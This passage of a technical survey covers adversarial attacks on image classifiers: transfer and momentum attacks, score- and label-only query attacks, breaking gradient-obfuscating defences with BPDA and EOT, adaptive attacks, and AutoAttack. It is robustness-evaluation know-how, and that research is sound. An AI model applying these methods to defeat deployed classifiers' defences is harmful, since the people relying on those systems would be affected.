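*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are orthogonal to each other, even though the networks' decision boundaries align well. This seems to contradict the account based on alignment. But two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 would look like a right angle and still be about twenty times what chance would produce. At that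 cosine, the linear formula implies that an attacker would need a change twenty times as large as the target's own minimum distance. Liu's group saw roughly this pattern. Changes with a root-mean-square size below 2 of the 255 pixel levels fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly, while changes of about 23 levels usually transferred.

### Whether one-step attacks transfer better

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeats an early observation by Kurakin's group that BIM examples transfer less well than FGSM examples, and claims more generally that stronger attacks are typically less transferable. A common explanation is that FGSM uses only the first gradient, whereas an iterative attack goes on to exploit details of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share.

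Some of the difference may be due to the size of the perturbation. At the same ε, FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full amount. An iterative attack can leave many pixels short of the limit, which makes its perturbation shorter in ℓ2. A minimum-norm attack is at a greater disadvantage because it stops as soon as the surrogate is wrong. In the linear example it moves the input by 0.28, but the target's boundary in that direction is at 0.3125, so the target still gives the correct answer.

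Raising the confidence parameter κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this. With κ = 1, the attack moves the input by 0.48 and takes the target's score to −0.80, well across the boundary. A κ of 0.17 would have been enough to cross it. Szegedy's group achieved much the same thing by lengthening their finished perturbations.

Liu and colleagues compared attacks using perturbations of equal size, about 23 levels, on 100 images that five ImageNet networks all classified correctly. They made examples on one network and tested them on another. Averaged over the twenty ordered pairs of different networks, a 100-step attack fooled the second network 80% of the time and a one-step attack 82%. Nearly all of the gap came from examples made on GoogLeNet. This one-step attack kept the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. FGSM, which keeps only their signs, transferred worse than either attack.

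So taking many steps did little harm to transfer once the perturbations were the same size. The experiment did not test minimum-norm attacks. Liu's group called the 100-step method "optimization-based", but they set its distance penalty to zero and controlled the size of the perturbation with the optimiser's step size.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues designed an iterative attack specifically to transfer well. Their momentum FGSM, from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), adds up the gradients from successive steps:

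gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y)/‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁)).

The attack starts with g₀ = 0 and takes T steps of size α = ε/T. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm gives every step equal weight regardless of gradient size. A larger μ makes the influence of earlier gradients fade more slowly, and μ = 0 gives BIM. Dong's group argued that BIM greedily follows each new gradient into poor local maxima, and that momentum keeps the direction stable.

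The quadratic margin from the previous section, 0.1 − δ + 1.2δ², shows how momentum works and how it can make an attack fail. With steps of 0.25, BIM turns back at 0.5, where the model misclassifies the input. With μ = 1, momentum carries the attack on to 0.75, where the accumulated direction cancels out. The margin there is 0.025, so this model is correct again. If the dip in the margin is peculiar to the surrogate, passing over it may help against another network.

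Later evidence also contradicts the idea that more steps make examples less transferable. In *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) ran several targeted iterative attacks against DenseNet-201, an ImageNet network. The success rate of one attack, which combined momentum with random changes to the input, rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer than the usual 40 steps. The examples had fooled the surrogates almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped then would have missed most of the improvement. The extra steps mainly raise the surrogates' confidence in the wrong class, as a larger κ does.

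However, against an adversarially trained network, one of these attacks, run untargeted, did best after about ten steps and then got worse, even though its loss on the surrogates kept improving. The best number of steps depends on the target network, and Suya and colleagues found no reliable way to predict it from the surrogates alone.

### Transferring a chosen class

It is much harder to make another network predict a particular wrong class. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples made on a single network fooled others fairly often but almost never produced the intended class. They therefore optimised each image against several surrogates at once. As the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the formula, the attack minimises

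−log(Σᵢ αᵢ·pᵢ(x + δ)) + λ‖δ‖,

where pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the chosen class and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A perturbation that depends on the quirks of one network scores badly here, because it raises only one term of the sum.

With this method, a large proportion of the targeted examples produced the chosen class on a network outside the ensemble. Some also worked on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. This was a harder test than the one by Papernot's group. Liu's group did not know Clarifai's model or training data and did not query the service to build their surrogates, and its labels were very different from ImageNet's.

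### Transfer against robust networks

Most of these experiments used large perturbations and ordinary networks. Djilani and colleagues tested thirteen black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with the much smaller ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The three strongest changed an ordinary ResNet-50's prediction for 81% to 90% of the images. Against a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training, every attack had a success rate below 17%.

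More advanced defences reduced the rates further. Swin-L, a large transformer network, was the most robust model in the study. No attack that relied on transfer from ordinary surrogates changed more than about 1.3% of its predictions. Adversarially trained surrogates raised the success rate of the GHOST attack from 0.53% to 8.16%, and that of BASES from 1.26% to 12.55%. BASES combines transfer with queries to the target, which it uses to decide how much weight to give each surrogate. With white-box access, AutoAttack succeeded on 26% of the images. An evaluator who used only these black-box attacks would therefore have missed at least half of the images that a white-box attacker can break.

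The robust surrogates were much worse against an ordinary network, where success rates fell by an average of 35 percentage points. Gradient alignment may explain this. Across 1,000 images, Djilani's group found that the gradients of robust targets were more closely aligned with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. They report that BlackboxBench, a 2025 benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, also found better transfer between models trained in similar ways.

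A defence that combined a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second in white-box tests with AutoAttack, but it was weaker against several transfer attacks than networks with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect that adversarial examples made on ordinary surrogates exploit the defence's ordinary network.

### Queries that return scores

An attacker who can see the target's probabilities can measure its gradient instead of borrowing one. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, changes one input value at a time and records the effect on an objective f:

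∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

Here eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere, and h is a small step. For the linear surrogate of the earlier example, the score is the log of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, so the attacker can calculate it from the output. The score is 1.43 at x₁ = 0.61 and 1.37 at x₁ = 0.59. The estimated slope is 0.06/0.02 = 3, which is exactly the weight.

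ZOO uses these estimates to optimise the Carlini–Wagner objective, in place of the exact gradients that the white-box minimum-norm attack computes. Its drawback is that a full gradient takes two queries per input value, which is 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a typical ImageNet image.

Later methods save queries by changing all the values at once. The difference between f(x + σu) and f(x − σu), for a random direction u and a small σ, gives the slope along u. Multiplying each slope by its direction and averaging over many directions estimates the whole gradient. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* uses such a method, called NES. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) reports that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than changing one pixel at a time.

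*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* reports that attacks using estimated gradients succeeded about as often as the best white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker can see the model's scores and make enough queries.

### Queries that return only a label

Finite differences fail when the target returns only a label, because a small change to the input usually leaves the label unchanged. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, so label-only attacks start with an image that the target already misclassifies and work back towards the original. The Boundary Attack obtains its starting image by adding more and more noise. It then follows a random walk along the boundary, keeping the steps that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label.

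HopSkipJump replaces the random walk with an estimate of the direction in which the boundary faces. It repeats three operations:

1. Search by halving between the original and a misclassified image to find a point on the boundary.
2. Query many small random steps from that point. Add up the steps that give a wrong label, subtract the others, and average the result.
3. Move in the resulting direction, further into the wrong class, and start again.

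The point (0.432, 0.276) lies on the boundary of the linear surrogate. Increasing either input by 1 gives class A and decreasing either by 1 gives class B, so these four queries produce the estimate (−0.5, −0.5). This is close to the true direction of (−3, −4), and the average over many random steps converges to that direction.

ZOO, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump look for the smallest perturbation. Other query attacks, such as the Square Attack, which uses the model's output scores, search at random within a fixed perturbation budget without estimating a gradient. Suya and colleagues report that gradient estimation tends to work better for minimising the perturbation, and gradient-free search for fixed budgets, especially in ℓ∞.

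### What 164 black-box attacks assume

Suya's group collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker has, rather than by algorithm. Their taxonomy has four dimensions:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt
- whether the target returns a label, the scores of its top few classes, or all its scores
- how closely the attacker's own data match the target's training data
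- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

These give 24 combinations, and the group knew of no attack for 12 of them. One of those 12 is an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, which they consider perhaps the most realistic case. For targets that return only their top scores, as many commercial services do, they found just one attack designed for this setting. They adapted the Square Attack to use the top score, and it clearly beat the existing attack, but a method that used only the label usually did better still. Since that method had less information, attacks for this setting were evidently making poor use of the score.

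The taxonomy also showed that some comparisons had been unfair. One attack with four surrogates needed an average of 1,242 queries, and its designers had compared it with the Square Attack, which had no surrogates and needed 2,317. When Suya's group gave the Square Attack the same surrogates, its average fell to 117. The group first tried examples made on the surrogates, then ran the Square Attack only on the images for which these failed.

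### Optimisation without gradients

Zarzecki and Arabas use "optimisation" in yet another sense. They work on global optimisation, the search for the best of many local optima, and propose black-box attacks as a test for its algorithms. Their attacker sees all the probabilities and maximises

−log p_y(x + δ) − α‖δ‖₂², with every entry of δ between −ε and ε,

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. This combines the budget of a fixed-budget attack with the distance penalty of a minimum-norm attack.

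They first ran a simple local search many times on each image with different random choices. The runs ended with perturbations of different quality, which shows that the problem has many local optima. They then tried an evolutionary algorithm, several forms of differential evolution and other methods that improve a population of 500 candidate perturbations by combining and altering them.

On a small CIFAR-10 network, the perturbation budget ε had the largest effect on success. With ε = 0.1 or 0.2, most methods changed the label of more than half of the images. With ε = 0.01, they almost always failed. In the runs without a distance penalty, differential evolution succeeded on 2.6% of images at this smallest budget, and each success came from the first perturbation it tried, so the successes were due to the random start rather than the search.

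By comparison, Carlini and Wagner's white-box ℓ∞ attack needed an average change of only 0.013 to reach a random target class on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The networks differ, but the gap suggests that ignoring gradients makes these global methods much less effective.

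## Defences that hid their gradients

An attacker who has a network's weights can run every black-box attack as well as every attack that needs gradients, so a white-box attacker should never do worse than a black-box one. In 2018, white-box attacks sometimes did do worse in tests of new defences, because a defence had spoiled the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation had done this by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that most of the new defences at a leading machine-learning conference had a similar flaw. They say a defence has obfuscated gradients when its design necessarily deprives gradient attacks of useful gradients, and they distinguish three types.

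### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative or because of numerical errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually produces the same row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

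Stochastic gradients vary between computations because the defence makes random choices whenever it classifies an image. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, switches off neurons at random and scales up the others to compensate. An attacker who computes a single gradient learns how to fool one random version of the network, but the defence will classify the adversarial image with a different one.

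Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence repeats a computation many times before it classifies the image. By the chain rule, each repetition multiplies the gradient by another factor. If every factor is 0.5, a hundred repetitions shrink the gradient to about 10⁻³⁰ of its size, and if every factor is 1.5, they enlarge it by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to move each input to a more probable image nearby, has this problem. The PixelDefend paper dismissed attacks that backpropagate through the whole system partly for this reason.

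### Recovering a useful gradient

Athalye and his colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that shatter gradients. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces the layer responsible with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the layer changes its input only slightly, the approximation can be a function that returns its input unchanged.

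Suppose a defence rounds both inputs to the nearest tenth before passing them to the linear classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.4. The gradient through the rounding is zero. If the attacker ignores the rounding on the backward pass, the gradient of the score is (3, 4) again, so the attacker lowers both inputs. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.26, the input (0.6, 0.5) becomes (0.34, 0.24). The defence rounds this to (0.3, 0.2), which has a score of −0.7, so the attack succeeds.

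BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real layer. Using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and ineffective against PixelDefend.

For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the defence drops one of the two inputs at random and doubles the other. The gradient of the score is then (6, 0) or (0, 8), with an average of (3, 4). An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 who sees only the first gradient lowers only x₁, and the classifier is still correct whenever it drops x₁. An attacker who averages lowers both inputs, which makes the two possible scores −0.3 and −0.4, so the prediction is wrong whichever input the defence drops. Against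 stochastic activation pruning, averaging ten draws per step gave a useful gradient.

The third remedy is a change of variables, like Carlini and Wagner's use of tanh. Defense-GAN replaces each input with a similar image that its generator G can produce, and finding this image takes a long optimisation. The attacker can avoid differentiating through that optimisation by searching over the generator's input z and submitting G(z), which the defence should leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples this way that would defeat the defence if it always found the nearest image exactly. In practice it finds that image only approximately, so it altered the examples. Athalye and colleagues then switched to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend.

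### How far the accuracy fell

The group examined the nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, within the perturbation budgets the defences' designers had chosen. The table shows the cases with a clear earlier figure.

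| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

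The designers of random resizing had called an attack over more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye's group carried one out using EOT, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. The group also argues that slowing an attack, for example from one second per image to ten, doesn't make a defence more robust.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients were Mądry's adversarial training and a related method, and the group could not push either below its claimed accuracy. Mądry's network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced this to 30%. The designers had trained that network against an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so it did not become robust to stronger attacks.

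### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect the attack:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. More steps should find a higher loss, so the iterative attack has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Examples transferred from another network cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
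- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so success is always possible.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not increase the success rate, as happened with the one-step attack on Inception v3.

An evaluator can check for these signs without understanding the defence, but the list may not catch every case, and researchers can misread the signs. The designers of a defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, and cited the fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, so a ten-class classifier can be right only about a tenth of the time. The attack must therefore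 have missed many adversarial examples.

### Thirteen defences and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence, using full knowledge of how it works. Almost no defence papers tested against one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether the newer tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reduced the robustness of all thirteen substantially below what their papers had claimed.

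They first read each paper and its code to look for reasons why the original attack might have failed. They then wrote a loss that gradient descent could follow, chose a way to optimise it, and revised both after each attempt. They kept each attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and used only known techniques. The table shows five of the results, all on CIFAR-10. The budget was 0.01 for the diverse ensemble and about 0.031 for the others.

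| Defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | What the new attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | averaged gradients over 20,000 random points |
| A new training loss | 24% | under 0.5% | used a loss that matched how the network classifies |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | removed numerically unstable steps and used a logit loss |
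| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | used longer steps, more of them, restarts and a second attack |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | computed gradients through the defence's random mixing |

The k-Winners-Take-All network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the logits change abruptly and the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to the surrounding region. Averaging over random nearby points recovers the general slope. EOT was intended for randomised defences, but the same kind of averaging also works on this deterministic network.

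The diverse ensemble shows how much an attack's settings matter. Its designers had tested it with many attacks, but several, including BIM, PGD and a momentum attack, were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too. The designers had also run the attacks for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three repetitions to 7%. It then fell to 5% under an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original, and to zero when that attack was repeated on the images still classified correctly.

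Another of the thirteen, a detector called The Odds are Odd, adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the logits change in an unusual way. Minimum-norm attacks such as Carlini–Wagner stop very close to the decision boundary, so noise easily changes the prediction. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD keep raising the loss and produce abnormally confident predictions, which the detector also flags. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a perturbation that made the logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. The resulting images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught at most 17% of them. When they averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none, although its designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. The designers had also tried averaging over the noise, but with the standard PGD objective, which still produced overconfident predictions.

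No single change to the attack would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr's group concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that someone has to fit each one to its defence. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the failure of existing attack lists does not rule out a program that searches for attacks. But that failure does mean that surviving a fixed list is weak evidence of a defence's robustness. The group also notes that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

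### Detecting a failed attack

A program can detect that an attack has gone wrong, though designing an attack may need a person. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways a gradient attack can fail, with a test and a remedy for each.

| Failure | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | BPDA |
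| Uninformative gradient | The loss changes by at least 10% on average within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| Wrong output | The last point is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best point |
| Attack stopped too early | At least 1% of the total fall in the attacker's loss came in the last ten steps | More or longer steps |
| Attack not adapted to the defence | The example fools the surrogate but not the full defence | Attack the whole defence |
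| Attack stuck | It fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The third failure is a programming error: the code checks only the attack's final point, even if an earlier point was misclassified. The group found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. Code with this error would report failure for the momentum attack on the quadratic margin in the previous section, which passed through a misclassified point but ended at one the model classified correctly.

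Pintor's group applied the tests to seven defences, with 100 test images for each. The original attacks had left accuracies between 32% and 95%, and the repaired attacks left between 0% and 9%. The highest remaining accuracy was for k-Winners-Take-All, where two of the tests still indicated a problem. Tramèr's attack, which took its average over ten times as many points, had already reduced that defence's accuracy to nearly zero. Researchers already knew that most of these evaluations were wrong, so the experiment shows that the tests recognise known failures but is weaker evidence that they would recognise new kinds.

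The group also ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with two losses. A distilled network's accuracy under attack was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with a loss based on differences between logits. For a defence called Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the figures were 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with the logit loss. An evaluator who used only one loss would have badly overestimated one of these defences.

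Six further networks with published robustness claims all failed the unlimited-budget test on some images, and Pintor and colleagues call the networks' evaluations unreliable. A failure shows that the attack misses adversarial examples that must exist somewhere, but not how many of them lie within the budget of 8/255, so the networks' true robust accuracy could be only slightly lower than reported. Even when none of the six tests finds a problem, a stronger attack may still exist.

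### Numerical errors in cross-entropy

A gradient can also be wrong on a network with no unusual layers. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of cross-entropy is

Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y), summed over the wrong classes i,

where z stands for the logits and pᵢ is the probability of class i. If the network is very confident, every pᵢ is tiny, and the computer may round the products to zero, as with defensive distillation, or lose most of their digits. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse this error for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after the attack succeeds.

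Yu and colleagues propose T-MIFPE, which builds on an earlier loss called MIFPE. MIFPE divides all the logits by the current gap between the two largest before computing cross-entropy, and treats that gap as a constant when differentiating. For the linear classifier scaled up by 100, whose gradient had disappeared, this reduces the score from 140 to 1. The probability of the wrong class is then 0.27, and the gradient points in the right direction again. T-MIFPE also multiplies the rescaled logits by a factor chosen to minimise the worst-case error. Yu and colleagues report that it makes stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the original MIFPE and two logit losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They argue that the logit losses lose information because they use only some of the logits.

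Rescaling works well when numerical error is the only problem. Tramèr's group tried a simpler version on the defence with a new training loss, dividing its logits by a large constant. Those logits were typically near 0 for the predicted class and −200 for the others. The change lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, while an attack loss written for that defence lowered it to below 0.5%. A divisor that scales with the gap between logits at each step might have worked better, but rescaling cannot supply a derivative for a non-differentiable layer or remove the randomness from a stochastic defence.

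### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, from June 2026, presents disrupted gradients as a useful defence. It treats each classification as an action. During training, the network picks a class at random half the time and otherwise according to its own probabilities, and it receives a reward if the class is correct. The trained networks have small input gradients whose direction changes sharply from step to step. The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training or reinforcement learning (RL), each with and without adversarial training on FGSM examples.

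| Attack | Ordinary | Ordinary, adversarial | RL | RL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 PGD, budget 7 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Best transfer from another ordinarily trained network, same budget | 7.2% | 9.5% | 7.9% | 22.6% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, budget 8/255 | 13.4% | 25.1% | 15.8% | 38.5% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 19.6% | 12.0% | 32.4% |

For plain RL, these tests clearly distinguish robustness from obfuscation. Transferred examples reduce accuracy from 55.8% to 7.9% at the same budget, which is Athalye's second warning sign. RL and ordinary training show almost no difference under the gradient-free Square Attack or under ℓ∞ PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient. The study concludes that RL makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

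The result for RL with adversarial training is less clear. Its accuracy is 48.6% under direct PGD but 22.6% under transfer attacks, so direct PGD overestimated its robustness by at least 26 percentage points. Some of the gain still looks real, because the method does better than ordinary adversarial training under transfer, and its lead of about 13 points under the Square Attack cannot come from misleading gradients. However, the Square Attack relies on the network's scores, and the study suggests that a flatter loss may also slow this kind of search. The adversarial training used for comparison is also weak. It kept 38.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, while Mądry's larger network kept 45.8%.

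The ℓ2 attack seems to have been weak in general. An undefended, pretrained ResNet-18 kept 67.6% accuracy at a budget of 7, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 32 of the 255 pixel levels. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of only 0.33 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The study attributes the ResNet-18's accuracy to smoother representations in deeper networks, but a failed attack is a likelier explanation. On the RL network, successive gradients often pointed in partly opposite directions, which can also happen when an attack repeatedly overshoots because its steps are too long.

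The study calls AutoAttack adaptive because it adjusts its own search. Athalye and Tramèr use the term for an attack designed against a particular defence, and nobody designed AutoAttack for RL-trained networks. The study leaves an attack designed for them to future work. An obvious first attempt would be to average the gradient over nearby points, which recovered the general slope of k-Winners-Take-All.

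## AutoAttack and RobustBench

An adaptive attack takes expert work for each new defence, and most papers on defences had relied on PGD or weaker attacks such as FGSM. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) set out to build a test, AutoAttack, that anyone could run without choosing settings. AutoAttack combines four attacks and has become the usual minimum robustness test for image classifiers. It is also the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks.

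### Where PGD goes wrong

PGD uses a fixed step size that the user has to choose, and the best size differs from network to network. In Croce and Hein's tests on networks from Mądry's group and on TRADES networks, the loss stopped rising after a few steps unless the step size was very small, and very small steps did not give better results. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an evaluation's strength.

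PGD also usually maximises cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the logits are large, as it did on distilled networks. Changing the step size cannot fix this. A different kind of attack would have exposed some of these failures, but most evaluators ran only PGD and its weaker variants.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) leaves the user one choice, the number of steps N. It begins with a step η of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and shortens it when progress stalls. Each update takes an ordinary PGD step to a trial point z, then adds some of the previous movement as momentum:

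z = P(xₖ + η·sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

P projects a point back into the allowed region. This is the ℓ∞ version, and for ℓ2 the attack uses the gradient scaled to length 1 instead of its sign.

The attack reviews its progress at checkpoints, which come closer together as the run goes on. For N = 100 they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step length if either of these conditions holds:

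- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not shorten the step there.

After halving the step size, APGD restarts from the best point it has found. The large early steps explore the allowed region, and the smaller later ones refine the result. Because the checkpoints scale with N, a longer run spends more iterations exploring, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

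The quadratic margin from the section on PGD, 0.1 − δ + 1.2δ² with a budget of 1, illustrates the procedure. Starting from δ = 0, the first step ends at the budget limit, δ = 1, as FGSM did. The next two steps reach −0.25 and then 0.375, where the margin is −0.106, close to its minimum of −0.108. The fourth step overshoots to 1 again, and the attack keeps jumping around the minimum. Only about a third of these steps raise the loss, so at the first checkpoint APGD halves the step size and returns to 0.375.

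Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three step lengths, each with and without momentum. They ran every attack for the same number of steps on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The exceptions were mainly defences that masked their gradients. On those, PGD did best with steps of 2ε, probably because such long steps make it something like a random search.

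### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

To replace cross-entropy, Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct class's logit and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, as in the Carlini–Wagner loss. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the network is correct and becomes positive once it is wrong.

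Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the DLR loss stays the same. Suppose the first of three classes is correct:

| Logits | DLR loss | Carlini–Wagner loss | Total probability of the wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 3, 0 | −12/15 = −0.8 | −12 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 150, 30, 0 | −120/150 = −0.8 | −120 | 8 × 10⁻⁵³ |

In the second row, the probabilities of the wrong classes round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. One published CIFAR-10 network had this problem without any deliberate gradient masking. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while a targeted APGD attack with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.2%.

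The table below gives the average robust accuracy of the 43 networks under APGD and under the PGD version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss mattered more than automating the step length. Switching PGD from cross-entropy to the Carlini–Wagner loss lowered average robust accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while replacing PGD with APGD and keeping cross-entropy lowered it by 0.8. The Carlini–Wagner and DLR losses performed similarly on average, but on individual networks Carlini–Wagner was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

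### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. A targeted version of FAB, the minimum-norm attack that follows the decision boundary, with the same nine targets.
4. Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

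APGD with cross-entropy loss takes little computation and lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, which helps against randomised defences. Targeted APGD with the DLR loss can handle badly scaled logits, and aiming at different target classes makes it search in several directions. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it beat the untargeted DLR version on 35 of 36 networks, in some cases by about 12 points. FAB can succeed on some networks with masked gradients. Its untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's thousand classes.

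Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is useful against networks whose gradients don't help the attacker. It uses random search, which tries a random change to the input and keeps it only if it reduces the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score.

The ℓ∞ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel of a stripe by ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε. It keeps the change if the margin falls. With AutoAttack's settings, the squares on a CIFAR-10 image start 29 pixels wide and shrink to 4. Andriushchenko's group chose squares because the filters in convolutional networks process small blocks of neighbouring pixels.

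The linear classifier shows why keeping improvements helps. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, an attacker who chose whether to raise or lower each input by coin toss failed three times out of four. If random search starts at the worst corner, with both inputs raised, the score is 3.15. Lowering the first input reduces the score to 1.65, so the search keeps that change. Lowering the second then reduces it to −0.35, and the attack succeeds.

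Each attack in AutoAttack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The standard evaluation therefore combines fixed-budget, minimum-norm and gradient-free attacks in a single score, without separating gradient-based from optimisation-based attacks.

### Retesting published defences

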